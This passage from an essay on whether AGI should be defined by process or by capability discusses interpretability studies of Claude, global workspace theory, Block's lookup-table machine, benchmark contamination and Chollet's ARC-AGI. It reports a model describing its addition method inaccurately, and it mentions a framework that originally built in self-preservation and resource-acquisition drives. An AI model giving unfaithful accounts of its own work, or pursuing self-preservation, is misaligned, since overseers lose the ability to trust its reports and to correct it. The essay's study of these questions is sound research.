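Subasioglu and Subasioglu also argue that performance-based definitions do not tell researchers what to build. "Outperforming 90% of humans" sets a level of performance without identifying the components a system needs. That is true, but a definition can be useful without being a construction plan. Doctors define a fever by temperature, even though this doesn't tell them how to bring it down. The verdicts also cast doubt on the five components as a plan for capable machines, since the systems with the most components can do the least. Subasioglu and Subasioglu can reply that they want to recreate human-like cognition, not maximise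 performance. Their argument would then support pursuing that goal, but it wouldn't justify reserving the name "general intelligence" for it.

A definition that does specify what to build can specify something dangerous. Subasioglu and Subasioglu originally included self-preservation and resource acquisition among their core directives, but they now acknowledge that AI safety researchers consider these hazardous goals for a machine. They have replaced open-ended acquisition with a resource need that the system can satisfy, and say the problem remains unsettled.

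They also acknowledge that they have not built a system with the five components. They regard Level 5 as necessary for True Intelligence but leave open whether it is sufficient. Two of their claims go beyond earlier cognitive architectures: that a system's drives shape how its knowledge is organised, and that a mind keeps making associations in the background when it has no task. They say that if both are false, their framework only restates existing work for a new audience.

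All five kinds of evidence in the framework are behavioural, even though the definition is about process. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that some behaviour reveals structure. They argue that only a system with organised, separately addressable knowledge could revise one piece of it without retraining. But in 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed single facts in GPT models by making a small edit to the model's parameters. After one such edit, a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other researchers later found that these edits often fail to change related facts that follow from the new one. The criterion may therefore be broadly right, but it has to specify how many of those related facts a revision must also change.

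Proponents of process-based definitions would prefer to examine a system's internal structure directly. They would count a component as present if researchers could find the features that implement it and show that suppressing or altering those features changes the behaviour the component is supposed to produce.

### Tracing a model's steps

Test scores can't replace this kind of examination. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite Krakauer's study of 39 models' results on 14 benchmarks. A single general factor explained as much as 92% of the variation in scores up to early 2024, but only about 64% later. They infer that the models' abilities are becoming less integrated. Yet they warn elsewhere that correlations between people's test scores don't show which processes produced those scores, and the same warning applies to machines.

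*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute network that replaces them with 30 million "features". Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others in producing the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute network, they tested the graph's account by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

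The model completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph showed the second route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step, because changing only that step changed the answer to the new state's capital.

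The model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. A process-based definition that distinguishes reasoning from recall would need to allow for a system that does both at once.

An experiment on addition found that the model followed two routes at the same time to add 36 and 59. One produced an estimate near 92. The other used a memorised table of one-digit sums to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The model thus combined a lookup table, like the one in the first pocket calculator, with an estimate, which neither calculator makes.

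When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model's reply was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The column calculator and most schoolchildren use that method, but the trace showed the same features active as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text. A system's own account of its method is therefore poor evidence that it meets a process-based definition.

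The same addition feature was active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one list of academic references, the model had to supply the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The feature helped the model predict 1995, and replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This suggests that the model reuses a general component rather than only storing separate answers to separate questions.

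These findings show that researchers can sometimes observe a process, but the method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they reported were successes, and even in those they found only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to. A trace can therefore establish that a model uses a certain step in a certain case, but it is much weaker evidence that a model never uses that step. A critic would need evidence of that absence to show that the model fails a process-based definition.

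### A workspace inside a language model

More recent work at Anthropic looked for a form of organisation, not just single steps. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars first formulated, describes the mind as many specialised processes that mostly work unconsciously and in parallel. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all the processes. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of something when this happens, and can then talk about it, remember it and reason with it.

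Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token, a word or part of a word. The researchers wanted to find the parts of these internal states that represent things the model could put into words. For each layer they calculated:

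J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

- h(layer) is the model's internal state at that layer, for one token.
- h(final) is its state at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The model uses this state to choose its next token.
- The derivative measures how much a small change in the first state would change the second.
- The average covers many positions in 1,000 different texts.

Multiplying an internal state by J, and then by the matrix that turns the model's last state into words, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state generally disposes the model to produce, now or later. Because J is an average, it picks out what the model could produce in many contexts, not only in one. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, because a table of derivatives like J is called a Jacobian. They call the part of the internal state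 that the lens picks out the "J-space".

In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar replacements produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in the smallest of three models and 70% in the other two.

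The J-space makes up only a small part of the model's activity. In one set of experiments, it accounted for 6–7% of the variation in the model's representations of concepts. When the researchers changed only that part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed everything else instead.

Other tests distinguished flexible thinking from routine processing. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said the passage was in French when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Information about the language remained elsewhere in the model, and only some tasks used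 the version in the J-space.

The team also suppressed the ten most active J-space patterns at each position. At the highest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. These detailed results are more mixed than Anthropic's summary, which says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The model solved mathematics problems much better when it could write out its working, presumably because it had less to hold in the J-space.

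Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the full architecture that the theory describes. They found no clearly separate specialised modules. Signals in the model pass only forwards through the layers, whereas in the brain they also travel back from the workspace to the processes that supplied it. With the lens, the researchers can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. They cannot make sense of some of its readings, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

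Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside opinion matters. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the experts it invited to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report exchanging several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the company was revising its report, partly in response to those exchanges. Their commentary is therefore expert scrutiny but not an independent replication.

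Subasioglu and Subasioglu write that language models lack both a workspace with limited capacity and a way to broadcast its contents back to specialised modules. The J-space is evidence that the models do have such a workspace. The claim about broadcasting still stands, since nobody has found such modules or a route back to them.

The findings also show how a behavioural test can miss a process. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to choose between two options, but wrote the start of its answer themselves so that it picked the one it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, and they interpret this as an unspoken objection. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option they had picked. If their interpretation is right, the model was monitoring what it said, but a tester who waited for it to correct itself, as the criterion for an orchestration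 layer requires, would usually have seen no correction.

### Checking for consciousness

A definition that requires conscious experience needs some way to check for it. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a checklist of 14 "indicator properties", each a feature of information processing that some scientific theory associates with consciousness. The more of these a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. They concluded that none of the AI systems they examined was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system that had the indicators.

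Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues found only a weak case that language models had any of them. The 2026 results allow a more detailed comparison.

| Indicator | What Gurnee and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Specialised systems that work in parallel | No clearly separate systems |
| A workspace with limited capacity | Typically about 25 active patterns at a time, which explain less than 10% of the variation in the model's internal state |
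| Broadcast of its contents to all the specialised systems | Many later parts of the model can use the contents, but earlier layers cannot |
| Attention that depends on the system's state and lets it consult the specialised systems in turn | The task affects what enters the J-space, but the mechanism is unknown |

On this comparison, the evidence is good for limited capacity and partial for broadcast. The other two indicators in the table depend on separate specialised systems, which the researchers did not find. The table covers only one theory, and the ten indicators it leaves out come from different theories or concern agency and having a body.

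Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. They found that suppressing part of the J-space made a model describe its own "experience" in a flatter, more mechanical way, and that the same thing happened when it described someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to help the model write about experience in general, whether or not the model has any.

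Butlin and colleagues' working hypothesis was computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Searle denies that such computations are sufficient, because he thinks a mind also needs the brain's causal powers. For him, the checklist would show only that a machine simulates the processes that accompany consciousness in people.

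The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi also rejects the hypothesis. His integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects within a system, not to the program it runs. In 2015 Tononi and Christof Koch argued that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. This is a problem for Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who claim that any system with their five components would also meet the necessary conditions for consciousness in both this theory and global workspace theory. On Tononi and Koch's account, a system could have all five components and still not meet integrated information theory's conditions because of its hardware.

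In 2025, Butlin, Long and a partly different group published a successor to the checklist. It uses the indicators only to raise or lower one's confidence that a system is conscious, depending on how plausible one finds the theories behind them. Someone who gives computational functionalism a 50% chance of being true might become somewhat more confident after reading about the J-space, while someone who agrees with Searle would not. The approach is useful for deciding how cautiously to treat a machine, but it would work badly as part of a definition of AGI, because people with different views about consciousness would disagree about whether a machine qualified even when they had the same evidence.

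### Justifying the choice of process

Anyone who proposes a process-based definition has to explain why a system needs that process and not another. The usual evidence is the human brain, the only system that nearly everyone accepts as generally intelligent. But a single example can show only that its features are enough together, not which of them are necessary. Humans have drives, specialised brain regions and bodies, but they also need sleep and run on glucose. To find out which features are necessary, researchers would need either several generally intelligent systems to compare or a well-tested theory of how general intelligence arises.

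Subasioglu and Subasioglu treat the brain only as evidence. They say they chose features of human cognition that are well established and "architectural rather than incidental", but which features are incidental is what needs explaining. They also chose features "that current AI systems either lack or approximate only superficially", so low scores for current systems are to be expected.

Wang instead defended his choice using standards that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed for making a vague concept precise: the new definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. These standards give reasons for preferring one definition to another without treating either as a discovery, but they can conflict. Wang's principle is simple and has guided decades of his own research, yet it departs from ordinary usage if a machine that answers every question correctly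 because it has all the knowledge and time it needs does not count as intelligent.

The justification for requiring a process also depends on the requirement's purpose. If people require a process because they think broad capability is impossible without it, an experiment could prove them wrong by showing that one broadly capable system lacks it. If they require it because they want to understand the human mind, or because they think a conscious machine would deserve moral consideration, such a system would not count against them. But it would show that their definition excludes a generally capable system, and they would have to persuade everyone else to use "AGI" for what they care about instead of general capability.

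## Whether equal performance can come from unequal intelligence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block challenged the assumption that a system that performs as well as a person must be as intelligent as one. He imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour but had, he wrote, "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he meant the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that makes one person cleverer than another. If Block is right, a definition of AGI may need to mention process as well as performance.

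### A machine that looks up its replies

Suppose programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour, provided one of them always responds sensibly. The list would be enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and typing speed is limited. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write whatever Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say.

A very simple machine could then use the list to take a Turing test. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth. If the judge mentions a sick cat and asks about it forty minutes later, the machine will reply suitably, because every conversation on the list makes sense as a whole.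 The machine works like the table calculator, but it looks up conversations instead of sums.

Block thought the machine's replies showed only the intelligence of its programmers. He compared it with a two-way radio, which is not intelligent but gives sensible answers because someone at the other end hears each question and thinks of a reply. Nobody hears the judge's questions to Block's machine, so the ability to answer them belongs to the machine itself. But he concluded that this ability is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he called "psychologism".

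Block considered the objection that he had simply given "intelligent" a new meaning. He replied with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The man seems to be a genius until someone notices the trick, and then his good moves stop counting as evidence of his intelligence. People already consider how a performance came about when they judge intelligence, at least when they discover that it merely repeats someone else's.

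Another objection is that programmers build every program, so no program could have intelligence of its own. Block answered that programmers who give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems don't think of its answers in advance. But if his conversation machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list.

Block argued that the machine's information processing is too simple for intelligence. His argument does not depend on whether the machine is conscious or what it is made of. Searle's Chinese room argument, by contrast, applies to programs of any complexity. Block disagreed with Searle and held that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent.

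Block's conclusion is also much weaker than most process-based definitions of AGI. He imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He thought denying their intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". So his argument excludes only one way of producing behaviour. He said the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but admitted he couldn't say much about what this richness is. His argument alone gives no reason to require a body, a set of drives or any of the other components that Subasioglu and Subasioglu list.

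### The size of the table

The obvious difficulty is that nobody could build the machine. A sentence or two runs to about 100 characters, and 26 letters and a space can form 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, strings of that length. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole string, the list would need about 10⁶³ universes. Block considered a similar objection, using an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ meaningful hour-long conversations.

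Most of the strings counted in the 27-symbol calculation are gibberish. A judge may type gibberish, and the machine needs a sensible answer to that too, such as asking whether the keyboard is broken. The objection also applies to ordinary English, though only for longer strings. English carries about one bit of information per character because each letter is fairly predictable from those before it, so each added character roughly doubles the number of likely strings. There are only about 10³⁰ likely strings of 100 characters, but the number passes 10⁸⁰ at about 266 characters, or some 50 words.

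Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary case can refute such a claim. Suppose someone defines a forgery as a painting that experts can tell from the original. The idea of a perfect forgery shows that the definition is wrong, even if no forger could paint one.

Block added some less convincing suggestions. Matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that a machine the size of a human head could store the whole list. The programmers might restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or arrange the list as a branching tree so that conversations that start the same way share one stored beginning. He conceded that such tricks only postpone the point at which the list becomes too big.

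Dennett proposed that the behavioural definition also require the system to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block replied that this requirement concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has accepted his main point.

His reply about logical possibility works against people who say that intelligence is just the capacity to converse sensibly. It has less force against those who treat good conversation as evidence of intelligence, because evidence can be excellent even if we can imagine it misleading us.

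### What a one-minute conversation can rule out

In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that Block was right in principle and that a definition of intelligence needs a condition against memorising. But he argued that a judge can check this condition through conversation alone, given a limit on how much information the universe can hold.

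First the judge needs to know that the system can converse in general, and was not just lucky. Suppose a system has this general ability if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge picks k sequences at random and passes the system only if it handles more than three-quarters of them. Shieber showed that the probability of wrongly passing a system without the ability is less than:

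e^(−k/16)

After 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500. After 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

The second step concerns storage. A memorising machine has to store replies for a large share of all possible conversations, and the number of possible conversations doubles with each extra bit of length. The longest conversation it can handle, in bits, is therefore about the base-2 logarithm of its storage capacity. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber generously raised this to 10²⁰⁰, but the logarithm is still only about 670. At one bit per character, that is 670 characters or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Any machine that can keep up a general conversation for longer must be doing something other than looking up its replies.

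Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) shortened the limit further. With one bit stored in every Planck volume of the universe, a unit so small that a proton contains more than 10⁵⁹ of them, the limit was 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older added less than one second. But a machine can't use storage so far away that the reply would arrive after the test had ended, and allowing for the speed of light reduced the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius that held a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, the limit was under six seconds.

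The same reasoning applies to language models. A model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 × 10¹² bits. A lookup table of that size could handle conversations of about 40 characters. Models hold sensible conversations thousands of times longer, so they can't be lookup tables like Block's machine, although they may have memorised particular answers.

Shieber's argument rules out memorising, but it doesn't show that every other method is intelligent. Block also described imaginary machines that need no gigantic table, such as a computer that works out a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. He thought these were "arguably" unintelligent and admitted that he had not fully made the case. They are much less persuasive examples of unintelligent machines because, unlike the lookup machine, a detailed enough simulation of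 someone solving a problem has to go through something that corresponds to solving it.

The argument also assumes that the judge's remarks could be anything. If the builders knew the questions beforehand, a tiny table would be enough.

### Capacity and exposure

Many AI benchmarks are fixed, often public lists of questions. Storing the answers to a few hundred questions takes almost no space. A model may store them without its developer intending it, because the questions may be on web pages in its training data.

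Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that a test score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. They point out that nobody thinks a competent adult unintelligent for failing to answer questions about an unfamiliar subject. Likewise, a low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or only that its training left something out, while a high score may mean that it has the ability or that it has seen the questions.

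Suppose two students each answer 80 of 100 exam questions correctly. The first had seen 60 of the questions beforehand and got all of those right, but only 20 of the other 40. The second had seen none of them. On a new exam of the same difficulty, the first student should get about 50 and the second about 80.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu go too far when they think this problem affects every test of what a system can currently do and that better benchmarks can't remove it. Testers can reduce the problem by writing new questions after a model's training has ended or by keeping their questions private. These precautions don't eliminate it, since a question can be new in its wording but familiar in kind. Outsiders also can't check most models' training data because, as Subasioglu and Subasioglu note, developers do not publish it.

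### Coding problems that models had already seen

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear case of exposure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault or missing feature and the code as it was before human programmers dealt with it. The model must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. AI companies had widely used the benchmark to report progress, but the problems and original fixes are public, and many developers train models on those projects.

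To find out what models had seen, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with 15 turns per model for each problem. For some tasks, all three could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem description. In one case, Gemini had only the task's identification number and reproduced details of both word for word. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

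OpenAI also had evidence that exposure raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting named "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a setting had perhaps been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. A better programmer who had never seen those versions would have had little chance of guessing the name.

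Flawed tests make inside knowledge of the answers more valuable. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A capable model without inside knowledge might therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, and this close to the ceiling, some of the remaining points go to models that remember the answers.

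OpenAI did not estimate how much exposure to the problems had raised any model's score. Its results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not that they solved most of them from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026 in a follow-up, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the faulty tests rejected correct work, while others accepted incomplete work. A score can therefore understate or overstate programming ability even without any exposure.

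### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A model can also pass a test it has never seen and still lack the ability that passing would indicate in a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might happen. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can find the mistake with a few questions.

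Mancoridis and colleagues use "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that a person could answer correctly only by understanding the concept. More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a rule that sorts valid examples from invalid ones, and a set of questions is a keystone if every human interpretation that agrees with the correct one on those questions agrees with it everywhere. But a model might have an interpretation that no human would have, and could therefore answer all the keystone questions correctly and still be wrong about other examples. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

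Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked each model to define a concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept in three ways.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
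| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of figures differ for the first task because the researchers doubled its error rate. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so doubling the rate makes 1 represent guessing. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't fit the scheme.

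The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then, in a separate conversation, to judge which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, did so under 2% of the time. This suggests that such inconsistency is not a fixed feature of language models.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not give people the same tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If people who define a concept correctly also misuse it 30% of the time, the models' errors are not especially inhuman. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person with a correct understanding would make, but the examples don't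 show how often such mistakes occur. The critique wrongly halves the failure rates for all three tasks, when the researchers had doubled only the first.

All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for the systems of late 2026. But the reasoning behind the study doesn't depend on the rates. An exam designed for people is a valid test of a machine only if the machine's mistakes follow patterns similar to people's.

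Block's machine matches an intelligent person on every possible test of conversation, so further testing would never reveal a difference. But in this study and the coding benchmarks, a model that can define a rhyme scheme but not use it, or that has memorised some answers, matches a competent person only on the first test, and a second test reveals the difference. These cases are good reason not to trust a particular score, but they don't show that systems with equal capabilities can differ in intelligence.

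### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed taking exposure into account in the definition itself. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

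intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

- Skill is how well the system performs the task after learning it.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those the system learned from. If they are all the same, it is zero.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system had before it began learning the task.
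- Experience is the relevant information that it received while learning.

Suppose system A learns to sort photographs of birds by species from 100 labelled examples, and system B needs a million to reach the same accuracy. To compare them, one can measure both priors and experience in examples. System C has the same training as A, but its designers built in bird knowledge worth a million examples.

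| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.00225 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.00000045 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.00000045 |

All three systems are equally skilled, but by this measure A is about 5,000 times as intelligent as B on this task. C scores the same as B because knowledge counts the same whether it came from designers or from practice. Block's machine would score close to zero on conversation because its priors include every reply it could give.

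The real gap between A and B could be larger or smaller. After a million examples, fewer of the test photographs would be unlike anything B had seen, so its generalisation difficulty should be lower than A's. But Chollet counts only new and relevant information as experience, so a million nearly identical photographs would count as far fewer than a million. His full formula defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest programs that solve a task, so nobody can calculate them exactly, as is also true of Legg and Hutter's measure.

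The formula also leaves out computing power. Chollet noted that one could instead define efficiency by computation, time or energy, and a system that needs little data but a huge amount of electricity would then rate lower.

### How ARC-AGI applies the idea

Chollet published his definition along with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, green lines enclose parts of a black grid, and the rule is to fill the enclosed parts with yellow.

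The puzzles are meant to control most of the terms in Chollet's formula, not measure them directly, so that differences in skill become informative. Everyone receives the same few examples, which limits experience during the test. Each puzzle has its own rule, and some puzzles are secret, so remembering earlier answers should not help much. The puzzles also avoid language and cultural knowledge, and require only basic knowledge that people acquire very early in life, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers, and what symmetry looks like.

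This control is incomplete. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about a fifth of the secret puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Much of the intelligence involved was presumably the programmer's. Chollet's formula would count those operations as priors, but the test score did not account for them.

Training before the test causes a similar problem. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of a set of non-public puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on about 300 of the 400 public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, and Chollet had provided the practice puzzles for training. But people can solve many of the puzzles without practice, and the scores don't show how much the training helped the model.

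The people behind the test have changed it in response. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite very low scores on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025, as evidence that models did well on the first version without a general ability. Later models have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 too, so those low scores no longer describe the best systems. ARC-AGI-3, which figured in the September 2026 claims about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games without instructions. A player has to discover the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need. This brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, because it measures how much experience a system uses during the game instead of only fixing the amount in advance.

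### Whether this is still a capability-based definition

Chollet's definition is capability-based in some respects. Learning a new task from 100 examples is a capability, and a tester can measure it by supplying the examples and marking the results, without examining how the system works internally. The definition also sets no requirements for how the learning works, so a system that learned in a completely inhuman way could score as highly as a person.

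But no test of a system's behaviour can supply all the numbers in the formula. Estimating priors requires knowing what the designers built in and what the system learned before the test. These are facts about the system's history rather than its present capabilities or its process. Even a complete list of the training data wouldn't show whether the system looks up its answers or works them out.

Because Chollet's definition takes into account how a system acquired its skill, two systems with the same finished skill can differ in intelligence, even if neither resembles Block's table. Suppose A and B end up with identical bird-sorting programs. No test could tell the programs apart, but A would still get the higher score. Chollet avoids a contradiction by applying the word "intelligence" only to the learning system, not to the program it produces. The two learners do differ in capability, and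 a tester could show this by giving both of them 100 examples of something new, such as moths.

The definition is therefore best classed as capability-based. The relevant capability is the ability to learn, and testers have to state the system's history as one of the test conditions. For commercial language models, usually only the developer knows that history. Outsiders can give two models the same unfamiliar task and compare how quickly they learn it, but they can't tell how much of the faster model's lead comes from having seen something similar before.

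## The case for judging by capability alone, and the replies

Someone who accepts that Block's imaginary machine converses well without intelligence can still reasonably judge real machines by what they can do. Performance is measurable and determines how a system affects people. Judging by it doesn't favour minds like ours, and we already judge one another that way.

Each of these arguments might support the conclusion that "AGI" should mean a certain level of capability, or only that performance is good evidence of general intelligence, whatever that turns out to be. A medical example illustrates the difference. Doctors used to diagnose tuberculosis by symptoms such as a lasting cough and weight loss. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes it, and doctors could then discover that some patients with those symptoms had a different disease, because the symptoms were evidence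 of tuberculosis but did not define it.

### Measurement

Testers can give a machine a set of tasks, count its correct answers and let others repeat the test. They have no agreed procedure for detecting understanding or consciousness, which is why Morris and colleagues left both out of their definition.

But something that is easy to measure isn't necessarily the right thing to measure. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, imagines a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and announces that he has found some. Anyone can check the colour, but pyrite is yellow too. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that rising benchmark scores are not evidence that an AI system has the structure general intelligence requires, because existing benchmarks don't assess all the requirements.

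Chemists can correct the miner because they know what gold is made of, but nobody has an equally well-established account of intelligence. Feser proposes that it consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He may be right, but his account is as open to dispute as those of his opponents.

Some tests don't even measure capability well. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite research on medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing. If a model can answer questions about a scan without seeing it, its score doesn't measure skill at reading scans. Testers can check for this by withholding the scan, just as they can check for memorisation by asking new questions. These failures are a reason to improve tests of capability, not to base the definition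 on something else.

The measurement argument therefore supports testing for AGI by capability, but it supports defining AGI that way only if people must be able to apply the term now. Morris and colleagues had that practical aim.

### Consequences

A worker who loses a job to a machine is out of work whether or not the machine understands anything. Jones and Bergen (2025) make this point about their experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Whatever passing the test shows about intelligence, a model that can pass for a person in a short conversation could take over work that consists of such conversations, and could help someone deceive people or spread misinformation.

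The reply is that tests cover only some of the conditions a system will meet, and knowing its process helps predict what it will do in the others. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could also identify, almost perfectly, which hospital system an image came from, which could help them predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals' images than in others'. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data. Someone who knew that a network was relying on signs of the hospital could have predicted trouble before using it at a new hospital.

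Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of people and language models rating the reliability of news sources. The two groups' ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour "provides no insight" into whether the underlying process supports good judgement. That is too strong, because the behaviour did differ once researchers looked at confidence as well as ratings.

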